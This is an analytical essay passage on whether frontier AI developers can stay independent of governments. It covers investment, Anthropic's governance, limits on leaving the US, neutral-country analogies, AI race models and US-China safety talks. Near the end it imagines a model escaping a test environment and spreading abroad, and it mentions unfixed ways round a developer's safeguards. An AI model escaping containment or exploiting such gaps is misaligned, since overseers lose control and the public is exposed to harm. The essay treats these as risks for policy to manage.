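Gulf investors also buy shares in American developers. In 2024, while the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi state fund bought a large part of the stake.

By July 2025 Anthropic was considering investment from the Gulf. In a memo to staff that Wired published, Amodei admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was not thrilled about it. He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier and that a purely financial stake was acceptable, but he recognised that the prospect of more money later could give investors some influence.

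There is a real risk that a company's executives will drop plans because an investor might object. This is difficult to measure from outside, because a shareholder register shows who owns the company but not which plans its executives dropped. The risk is probably smaller when the company has many willing investors.

The US government also reviews foreign investments that could threaten national security, and it can block them or attach conditions. This gives Gulf funds a reason to accept shares that carry little control. Their governments also want American chips, so the US may have more influence over these investors than the investors have over the developers.

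The US also restricts American investment in Chinese AI developers. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have banned Americans from making certain investments, such as buying private shares, in Chinese developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Americans must report investments if the model uses more than 10²³ operations. The ban also covers models of any size that a company designs exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance purposes. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares. Congress wrote a version of the programme into law in December 2025.

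These rules push Chinese developers towards Chinese money, much of which comes from the state. They also help explain why Manus had trouble with both the US and Chinese governments. In 2025, the US Treasury reportedly questioned an American venture capital firm about its investment in Manus. The Chinese government later stopped Manus's sale to Meta.

### Does private ownership keep a developer independent?

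Private ownership gave Anthropic enough independence in 2026 to refuse the Pentagon's terms and then sue the government, which a state agency could hardly have done. But private ownership did not stop the export order in June, because a government can still limit the choices open to a company's owners.

Anthropic's structure is supposed to protect its mission from ordinary investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. A government that bought 5 per cent of the other shares would therefore control only about 2.5 per cent of the vote on those matters.

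The same structure might make a forced takeover cheaper. The US constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it seizes private property, so to control an ordinary company it would have to pay for about half the shares. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) reports that one special share at Anthropic carries the founders' votes and another carries the trust's right to appoint directors. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value. The government might try to seize just those two and pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to list.

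Porcaro calls this a novel legal approach that courts might distrust, and he doesn't expect it soon. A president acting without Congress would face another challenge. Engineers might also leave, taking much of the company's value with them. The argument is still a useful warning, because concentrating control in a few hands keeps out investors but means a government has fewer people it needs to pressure or replace.

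Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that the government's allies didn't need to buy Anthropic to gain influence there, because one of its four trustees runs a leading national security think tank. That trustee, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, joined the trust in June 2025. His background is relevant, but it is weak evidence of control, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand eight months after he joined.

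Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*), which suggests that the company expects more conflict. Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, so the warning is weak evidence about Anthropic's independence.

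#### What would count as evidence

A developer would give good evidence of its independence if it refused something important that its patron clearly wanted, and kept refusing even after suffering for it. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes close, but a refusal would be stronger evidence if the government had no alternative supplier.

Mistral is a weaker example. In 2023 France argued for lighter EU rules on AI models, partly to help European developers compete with American ones. In February 2024, soon after the EU settled the rules, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some European legislators complained. The deal fit poorly with France's hopes for European independence, but it did Mistral little harm because France kept supporting the company.

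Manus's owners were willing to defy their home government's wishes but could not make the sale last. Better evidence that Chinese developers can stay neutral while still depending on the state would be a laboratory that turned down an army contract, or published a model's weights after officials asked it not to, and still kept its access to state computing power.

Outsiders can infer very little about a developer's independence from the absence of open conflict with its government, because a developer that quietly obeys every request looks much the same as one that has never received any.

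## Whether a developer can move to neutral ground

A developer that wants neither its government's orders nor its support could try to leave the country. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Anders Woodruff argued in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the president could easily stop an American developer from leaving, and probably would.

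### What the company would have to take with it

Moving a developer's registered address abroad would change little. A company that still rented American data centres would depend on firms that must obey US orders. To escape those orders, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights too.

Under US export controls, taking an advanced chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner stays the same. Smuggling wouldn't solve this, because smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions.

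Woodruff points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as a way to stop the money and the weights from leaving. Once a president has declared an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A company could hardly leave without such transactions, since it would need foreign offices, banks and suppliers. The president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and defying either is a crime. Woodruff concludes that blocking a departure would be much easier than nationalising the company, which would need Congress's consent.

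The founders could instead abandon their American assets and start again abroad. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of data centres, have almost all their AI data centres in the US. The US government could also press foreign chipmakers that rely on American equipment to refuse the new company's orders, and any bank that wanted to do business in America would have to turn the company away.

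The emergency law is the weakest part of this argument, because it requires a threat from abroad and here an American company would be causing the threat. Woodruff replies that the government has interpreted that condition broadly. He also thinks the court ruling against Trump's tariffs, which were imposed under the same law, matters little because tariffs are taxes rather than restrictions. The controls on chips don't depend on the emergency law and might be enough by themselves.

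### What readers objected to

Several readers of the essay doubted that the government would stop a company from leaving. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). A government that lets its main rival buy these chips might also let a company move to Canada. Woodruff accepted this as weak evidence against him. But chip sales earn money for American companies and the government can stop them later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back.

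Even if no law prevents a company from taking its weights abroad, as another reader suspected, that offers little protection. In its June 2026 order, the government imposed a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. A developer that announced its departure could expect a similar letter well before it moved.

Individual researchers can move more easily than a whole company. Mistral employs many former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers and buys American chips, and the US government has not objected. Woodruff agreed that staff could leave, but said they could not take the weights, the money or enough chips with them. One reader thought money alone would determine whether a developer could move, citing figures that put 2025 venture investment at $340 billion in the US and $58 billion in Europe.

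It is also unclear where the company would go. Canada trades so heavily with the US that it would struggle to resist American pressure. Very powerful AI might help Canada resist, but the US government could seize such a system before the company left, and a company that left without one would have nothing to protect its new host with.

### Leaving slowly or starting elsewhere

Woodruff writes least about a gradual departure. He expects a backlash and thinks the company would still struggle without American banks and cloud providers. But a gradual departure would look much like ordinary foreign expansion, at least for a while.

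Suppose Larkfield starts with 500,000 chips in the US. It buys another 500,000 each year and installs 70 per cent of them in allied countries. After three years, more than half of its chips (1.05 million of 2 million) are abroad, even though it has not moved any out of an American data centre.

Larkfield would still be an American company, so US orders would also apply to its machines abroad. To change that, it would have to transfer its weights and ownership to a foreign company, and the government could block the transfer. The government could also stop the foreign expansion much earlier. The Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the US. A gradual move abroad might give Larkfield a fallback and some bargaining power, but it would not make the company independent unless US officials allowed it to leave.

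Woodruff's argument is about companies already in the US, so the best counterexample is a company founded abroad, which has no American headquarters to move. But it still needs chips, and even G42, with Abu Dhabi's money behind it, had to give up Chinese suppliers to get American chips. It also has a home government. France can give Mistral orders, so moving Larkfield's founders to Paris would change which government they had to worry about.

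### Singapore and Switzerland

Singapore has long promised to be a place that every side can trust, and both American and Chinese AI companies have come. Ang reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there, and that Anthropic has advertised jobs in finance, product support and economic research. Chinese companies are offering people with AI doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year to work in Singapore.

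Most of this work involves selling and adapting models rather than training the next one. OpenAI is using Singapore as a base for engineers who work inside customers' organisations. In January 2026 Singapore's government announced S$1 billion (about US$780 million) for AI infrastructure and skills, less than half of what Meta agreed to pay for Manus. Singapore is also short of land and electricity, and it paused approvals of new data centres between 2019 and 2022.

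Being based in Singapore has offered limited protection. It did not stop China from undoing the Manus sale, and the June order also cut off Singapore's access to Fable 5.

Switzerland has gone further towards a model of its own with Apertus, a public model released in September 2025. According to Swissinfo's *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland*, people had downloaded it more than a million times by about the end of the year. The Swiss government is spending 20 million francs until 2028 on the initiative behind Apertus, compared with 140 million over two years to renew its Microsoft licences.

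Apertus is far from the frontier. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words). By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier.

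Neither Singapore nor Switzerland could close the gap without American consent. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers' access to chips and advanced models depends on the great powers' trade policies. A Biden administration rule, since rescinded, gave 18 countries nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips, but both Singapore and Switzerland were left out.

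Switzerland may be more useful as a meeting place, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, or perhaps as a tester of other countries' models. It will host the global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Thilo Stadelmann, a Swiss AI professor, hopes the country's neutrality will help it bring rivals together, as it did for the Geneva Conventions.

### A laboratory owned by several states

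If one small state can't afford a frontier laboratory, several might share one. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which European states founded by treaty in 1954. Each member state has a vote, and Switzerland has agreed not to enter CERN's premises without permission, a protection that no ordinary company has from its host state.

The proposals for AI differ mainly in their members.

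| Proposed laboratory | Who would have to consent | Would it be neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle powers build it together, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests | The members, and in practice the US as the source of chips | Possibly, between the US and China |
| The US builds it with allies and companies, as Belfield suggests | The US, its allies and the leading developers | No, because it excludes China |
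| The US and China run it jointly, like the hypothetical OpenSeek | Both governments | Between those two, though other states might have no say |

US consent matters in every version. A middle-power laboratory could start without the US as a member, but the US government could deny it chips or attach conditions, such as a ban on Chinese staff. A joint laboratory would require each rival to share what it most wants to keep from the other. If the laboratory were also the only one allowed to train the most powerful models, every state with a frontier developer would have to agree to restrict its own companies.

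Shared ownership doesn't guarantee neutrality either, because a laboratory's member states can take a side together even if a treaty keeps any one government from taking control of it. CERN's member states voted to end its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, and the cooperation ended in November 2024.

### Companies that hid their nationality

Companies faced similar problems in the Second World War. Many German companies had expected enemy countries to confiscate their foreign property, so they had disguised their ownership behind firms in countries such as Switzerland. The disguise often failed. Beiersdorf, which made personal care products, lost foreign assets anyway and found them harder to recover after the war.

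American companies in Germany survived by splitting control. Local managers ran the German factories of Ford and General Motors and supported the Nazi war effort, while the parent companies supplied the Allies and kept the right to resume control after the war. This arrangement was neutral in the sense that it helped both sides, but few people would want AI developers to copy it. A developer that handed its model weights to local operators in rival countries could end up in the same position.

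Nestlé had a better claim to neutrality because Switzerland was outside the war, which helped its business in Japan keep going. In Latin America, the Danish construction company Christiani & Nielsen also stressed its country's neutrality, to counter an Allied blacklist. But Germany had occupied Denmark, so the Allies had an obvious reason to be suspicious.

### RISC-V moves to Zurich

The most successful recent move to neutral ground was by RISC-V International, which moved from Delaware to Switzerland in March 2020. The association maintains the RISC-V instruction set, a standard for the basic commands that software uses to control a chip. Its members had worried that politics might cut them off. The association said the move "alleviates uncertainty" and did not get around any existing restriction.

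The association grew from 236 members in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025, according to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, with a board drawn from the US, China and Europe. The growth doesn't prove that the move worked, because the standard is free to use and demand for chips was rising anyway. But American and Chinese companies did stay in the same organisation. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Alibaba are all members, according to Swissinfo's *How Switzerland could shape the chip industry's power balance*.

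The move also limited what the US government could do. It can no longer restrict the publication of the standard or Chinese companies' part in writing it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its only clear option is to restrict what Americans do there. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, called for Americans to need a licence before working with Chinese entities on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. A Senate letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2025) lists the move to Switzerland itself as a cause for concern.

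A frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic could not easily repeat this move, because it would have to take with it the things the US controls. RISC-V's contributors had already published the standard under open licences, so the association had no secret weights to export and no data centres to leave behind. Its nearest equivalent in AI is a group that maintains an open-weight model.

### Swift and the limits of a neutral utility

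Swift carries payment messages between more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. It is a cooperative owned by its member financial institutions, and it calls itself a "neutral utility" with no authority to make sanctions decisions. But it is based in Belgium, so it has to follow EU law.

In March 2012 the EU prohibited Swift from serving Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. Swift cut off about 30 of them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Swift reconnected many in 2016 after the EU lifted its sanctions on them. Since 2022 it has disconnected Russian banks on the same legal basis.

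In November 2018, the pressure came instead from the US, which had just restored its own sanctions on Iran and warned Swift that it could face penalties if it kept serving the sanctioned banks. The EU opposed those sanctions, but Swift suspended some Iranian banks anyway, saying it did so to protect the stability of the global financial system.

Moving to Europe may not shelter a developer from American pressure. Swift was based outside the US and had owners around the world, but the US could still threaten it because its members needed the American financial system. A developer in Zurich that needed American chips would be open to the same kind of threat.

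### Companies that left Russia before they had to

Companies also give up neutrality by choice. In *Why global firms are pushed to take sides in wars*, business professors Manning and Bamiatzi write that more than 1,000 foreign companies cut back in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Many acted before their governments had announced any official policy.

The figure does not come from the professors' own study. *The rise of partisan CSR* (Bamiatzi, Brieger and colleagues, 2025) examined companies in the Fortune Global 500, the world's 500 largest by revenue. It classified how companies took Ukraine's side, from symbolic gestures to military support, and looked at what drove them, including politics, economic dependence, imitation and legal requirements. Several companies, most of them non-Western, stayed neutral, and some of these profited from the war.

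The figure of 1,000 matches a count by the Yale School of Management. *The Russian Business Retreat* (Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how Yale used public statements to grade companies from A, for a clean break, to F, for business as usual. By December 2022 Yale had graded 1,381 companies, of which 328 had withdrawn, 496 had suspended most of their operations and 226 were carrying on as before. Yale said, in a passage quoted by beSpacific, that over 1,000 had gone beyond the legal minimum.

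Other researchers got far lower numbers by counting completed sales. Evenett and Pisani (2022), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, found that 8.5 per cent of EU and G7 companies had sold at least one Russian subsidiary by late November 2022. Their sample was 1,404 companies, according to the University of St.Gallen (2023). Sonnenfeld and his co-authors accuse some rival researchers of misrepresenting the data, but much of the gap comes from different definitions. Yale counts a company as retreating if it closed its shops but kept the lease, which Evenett and Pisani do not count as a sale.

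Western companies quickly announced which side they were on, but they often took a long time to give up their property in Russia. Kyiv School of Economics' *565 international companies have fully exited Russia* (2026) reports that 13.1 per cent of the companies tracked had left completely, 31.9 per cent were leaving or had suspended operations, and 55 per cent were still there.

Leaving Russia was also easier for some companies than for others. *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine* (Pajuste and Toniolo, 2022) found that, among large American and European companies, the quickest to leave had little revenue in Russia. It also linked boycott campaigns to withdrawal. Shell, by contrast, lost almost $5 billion by leaving a joint venture with Gazprom. Turkish Airlines, whose home country tried to mediate in the war, kept flying to Russia after Lufthansa had stopped.

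Even without a government order, staff, customers and competitors' behaviour might push an AI developer to take a side in a war over Taiwan within days. Manning and Bamiatzi recommend helping victims on both sides instead. They point to Comcast and Verizon, which each gave $1.5 million for humanitarian work in Israel and Gaza and faced no backlash. A developer could help hospitals on both sides defend their computers, though its own government might forbid some of that work.

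### When neutrality lasts

A company's neutrality has lasted best when its home state was also outside the conflict. Nestlé could point to Switzerland's position, and Turkish Airlines could point to Turkey's. An American or Chinese developer can't do the same in the US-China rivalry, because its own government is a party to it.

The company also has to be able to do without any one great power. Finnish shipbuilders, for example, had built specialised yards for Soviet customers and had few other uses for the yards as the Soviet Union fell apart. Their last profitable Soviet order dated from 1987, and they delivered no further ship to Russia until 2005, according to *Geopolitical Alignments in a Fracturing World Economy* in the Journal of Management Studies. An AI developer depends more on suppliers than on customers, but data centres full of American-designed chips are as hard to replace as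 the Soviet orders were.

Much also depends on how important governments think the product is. According to the AI Frontiers essay, middle powers will need a patron if the US and China treat AI mainly as a weapon, but may be able to buy from both if the two treat it more like oil. Companies in those countries would probably have similar choices. Governments are unlikely to tolerate neutrality from a developer whose model is unusually good at finding flaws in military networks, wherever the developer is based.

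Apertus meets these conditions fairly well. It comes from Switzerland, a neutral country, its makers have already published the weights, and no great power has much reason to fight over it. But they trained it on Nvidia chips, and a version that could match frontier models would need many more. The Swiss would then need the US government's permission to buy those chips, at the point when their model was becoming valuable enough that the US might refuse.

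## Rivalry and cooperation on safety

Few frontier developers can leave their home states, and both the American and Chinese governments want their own companies to stay ahead. Tegmark and others fear that developers in a national race will neglect safety. If they are right, a neutral developer should be more careful, since it has less reason to care which country wins, and should find it easier to work with foreign rivals. But only governments can take some safety measures, such as setting rules for every developer in the country or agreeing on limits with another state.

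### What enmity does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

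A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. The model leaves out values above 1, which would describe a team that hated its rival enough to prefer the disaster.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented Seattle developer, is racing a company in Hangzhou that has chosen a safety level of 0.9. If Larkfield also chooses 0.9, each company has an even chance of winning. If Larkfield cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 0.7.

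At an enmity of *e* = 1, Larkfield values only its own safe victory. Staying careful is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and cutting safety is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so it cuts safety. At *e* = 0.2, Larkfield also gets 0.8 whenever Hangzhou wins safely. Staying careful is now worth 0.45 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.81 and cutting safety is worth 0.49 + (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.706, so it stays careful. The two choices are equally good at an enmity of about 0.78.

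Larkfield's cut raises the chance of a disaster from 10 to 24 per cent. If Hangzhou then makes the same cut, each company is back to an even chance of winning, but the chance of a disaster rises to 30 per cent. At *e* = 1, each company's expected payoff falls from 0.45 before the cuts to 0.35 after them.

Larkfield also has to think about what Hangzhou will do. With the same invented numbers, its best choices are these:

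| Larkfield's enmity | If Hangzhou is careful | If Hangzhou cuts its safety to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.43 | Stay careful | Stay careful |
| About 0.43 to 0.78 | Stay careful | Cut |
| Above about 0.78 | Cut | Cut |

Between 0.43 and 0.78, Larkfield will be careful if it believes Hangzhou will be too, so talks and inspections could change its behaviour. Above 0.78, talks and inspections alone would not work, because Larkfield would take advantage of Hangzhou's caution.

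Larkfield can lower only its own enmity. The chance of a disaster would be 30 per cent if both developers cut back on safety, 24 per cent if only Hangzhou did, and 10 per cent if neither did. One careful developer helps, but most of the benefit comes only when its rival is careful too.

Neutrality is less certain to lower enmity. Larkfield could sell to every country on equal terms and still badly want to beat Hangzhou, because the winner might take most of the profits. A nationally aligned developer also fears what the other government would do with a victory. Amodei's argument for a democratic lead seems to imply strong enmity towards a Chinese developer and much less towards Google. The model can't represent that difference, because every team in it has the same enmity towards every other.

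### The case for fewer teams

The same model can also be used to argue for blocs. In it, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and a government that took charge of AI could merge its developers into one project. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge.

The size of the effect depends on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking, and on what the teams know. The table shows the chance of a disaster under the paper's formulas. It assumes that the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest equals what a team could gain by abandoning all precautions.

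| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Two very hostile teams are no more dangerous here than five teams that are half as hostile to each other. A supporter of blocs could fairly argue that merging the developers offsets the extra hostility.

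But that result doesn't hold if capability matters four times as much and each team knows only its own capability. The five milder teams then have a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the two enemies have an 8 per cent chance. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Geopolitical alignment also reduces the number of teams only if governments merge them, which neither the US nor China has done. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete, as do the many Chinese developers. This combination of two hostile blocs and many competing teams may be the worst in the model.

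Merging the American and Chinese developers would still leave other developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious of these programmes may determine the outcome.

A government could instead leave its developers separate and require a minimum level of safety. If American and Chinese law both required 0.9, Larkfield and Hangzhou could no longer cut to 0.7, whatever they felt about each other. Companies would struggle to achieve this alone, since any of them could abandon a voluntary promise when a rival got close.

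### The danger of knowing too much

In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. A team that learns its rival is just behind has a reason to take risks. This suggests that openness between rivals could make them less safe.

*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, finds that teams compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn that they are close. It also finds that a race is usually at least as dangerous, and often more so, when a small lead makes victory much more likely. American and Chinese models are now only months apart, so news about capabilities could well make both sides hurry. Developers can avoid some of this danger by sharing safety methods without revealing how good their next model is.

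### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are really reasons not to race. Supporters of a race tend to assume that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational and care most about survival. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman think a race increases three dangers:

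- War between great powers, since a state that expects to lose the race has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes.
- Loss of control over the AI, since the developers are in a hurry.
- Damage to liberal democracy, since whoever controls such a system would have enormous power at home as well as abroad.

They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, as Larkfield does when its enmity is above 0.78. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, as Larkfield does when its enmity is in the middle range. Rivals in a trust dilemma don't need to become friends, but each needs good evidence about what the other is doing.

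Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. A government that speeds up because it expects China to do so may therefore cause China to speed up. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

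*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a much gloomier model, in which the players race however large the possible catastrophe is, as if the risk didn't exist. The winner takes a large prize, but a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it, so holding back doesn't protect a player from its rival's mistake. That removes much of the value of waiting, which economists usually expect a rational investor to do when a mistake would cause large losses.

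The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The pessimistic model shows why one side has little reason to stop alone, but it doesn't rule out a deal to stop together. The risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides gives both a reason to want such a deal. Making one would depend on each side being able to catch the other cheating. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about cooperation than the record so far justifies, but their argument doesn't require either side to trust the other's intentions.

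A single developer can do little about this rivalry by slowing down. Whether or not it is neutral, it could do more by helping to develop ways to verify compliance with a safety agreement.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

American and Chinese developers have made the same safety promises at least once. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original 16. The Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

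The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In March, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. In January, the US had put Zhipu on an export blacklist, saying that the company helped China modernise its armed forces, even though Zhipu had made the same safety promise as American companies.

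In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry body. The two sides have therefore made fairly similar promises in separate forums, which falls short of cooperation.

### Scientists without a company to protect

Scientists have found agreement easier. Since October 2023, senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should help someone build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

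These meetings are the best evidence that independence from states helps people cooperate. But the scientists gave up very little by signing, because they had no model to delay or market to lose. The meetings gave both countries a shared description of the danger but placed no obligations on developers.

### Cooperation against a common rival

Developers inside one country have cooperated more closely. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety. The forum's *Membership* page also lists Amazon and Meta, and all six members are American. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety and intend to contribute. None of these conditions concerns nationality, so a Chinese developer could in principle qualify.

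In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. A year later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to share information about attempts by Chinese competitors to distil their models.

The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers had turned to Google's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. The crackdowns apparently had some effect, but sharing information had not made all three companies' models equally hard to copy.

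The Forum shows that geopolitical alignment can both help and hinder safety cooperation. A common rival gave three fierce competitors a reason to exchange warnings, but it also made the Forum less suitable for exchanging them with that rival. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai refers to the "so-called" risk of distillation and describes the companies as joining forces to curb Chinese competitors. Even if invited to join the Forum, a Chinese developer would have good reason to wonder what the members were sharing about it.

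### Three summits

The US and Chinese governments have gone further towards cooperation than the companies, though little of what they have agreed is specific. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and set up a council on trade at their Beijing summit in May. On 20 September, US officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

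Days later, at their summit in Washington, the leaders agreed to the alert channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither announcement describes the channel precisely. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

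US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the third summit that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump was describing the same trade-off that critics of racing worry about.

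In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should have at least "minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

Bessent reported one firmer result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, and that competition over AI would not affect this. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had said in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.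 The new pledge covers much more, but neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

These talks count against the idea that only neutral parties can cooperate across the rivalry. The rivals themselves negotiated, and they could discuss military operations, which no developer could have done on its own. The talks also went ahead even though the US tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A sceptic can reply that the channel they produced has no published rules and that the guardrails have no content.

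The channel is between governments. If a Larkfield model broke out of a test environment and began spreading abroad, Larkfield could tell US officials, who would decide whether to tell Beijing. A developer on good terms with its government might get its warning passed on faster, but a neutral one could warn Chinese developers directly, if the law allowed, without waiting for officials who might prefer to keep quiet.

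### Would an agency help?

OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the idea has not been adopted. The US and the Soviet Union both joined the IAEA in 1957, which shows that bitter rivals can belong to the same safety organisation.

The IAEA is a less encouraging model for AI inspections. Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the IAEA checks that they comply. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the US and China, accept inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect nearly every country except the US and China, the two that matter most for AI. Both would have to accept more from an AI agency than they ever have from the IAEA.

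Employees of AI companies have much less authority than governments. Over 1,300 of them signed a joint letter in July 2026, but it did not commit their companies to anything, and the agreements that followed in September were between states.

### What a developer can share with a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines four areas of safety research and how far cooperation in each could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It identifies shared protocols and verification methods as the best candidates for cooperation. Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are harder to share because they can involve national security secrets.

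Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement have kept it. Suppose the US and China agreed to limit the amount of computing used to train any model. Inspectors would need to confirm how much a data centre had used without seeing the model's weights or training data. Both countries would benefit from a reliable method, and neither would learn from it how to build a better model.

Applied to Larkfield, the same reasoning gives something like this:

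| What Larkfield might share | What a rival could do with it | Could Larkfield share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A method for verifying computing use | Check an agreement, or look for ways to cheat | Yes |
| A standard procedure for testing models before release | Test its own models | Yes |
| A warning that a model escaped from a test environment | Look for the same fault at home, and guess what Larkfield is building | Yes, with the technical details removed |
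| A way round its safeguards that it has not yet fixed | Attack Larkfield's customers | Only after fixing it |
| A training method that makes models follow instructions better | Make its own models safer, and also more useful to an army | Doubtful |
| Questions and answers from a bioweapons test | Learn which steps are hard and how to do them | No |

The training method is the difficult case because much of what makes a model safe also makes it more capable, since customers want a model that does what it is told. With Larkfield's help, a general might be able to rely on a model that was too unreliable last year. People who think the rival is dangerous will want to keep such methods secret, even though the rival's models may cause accidents without them.

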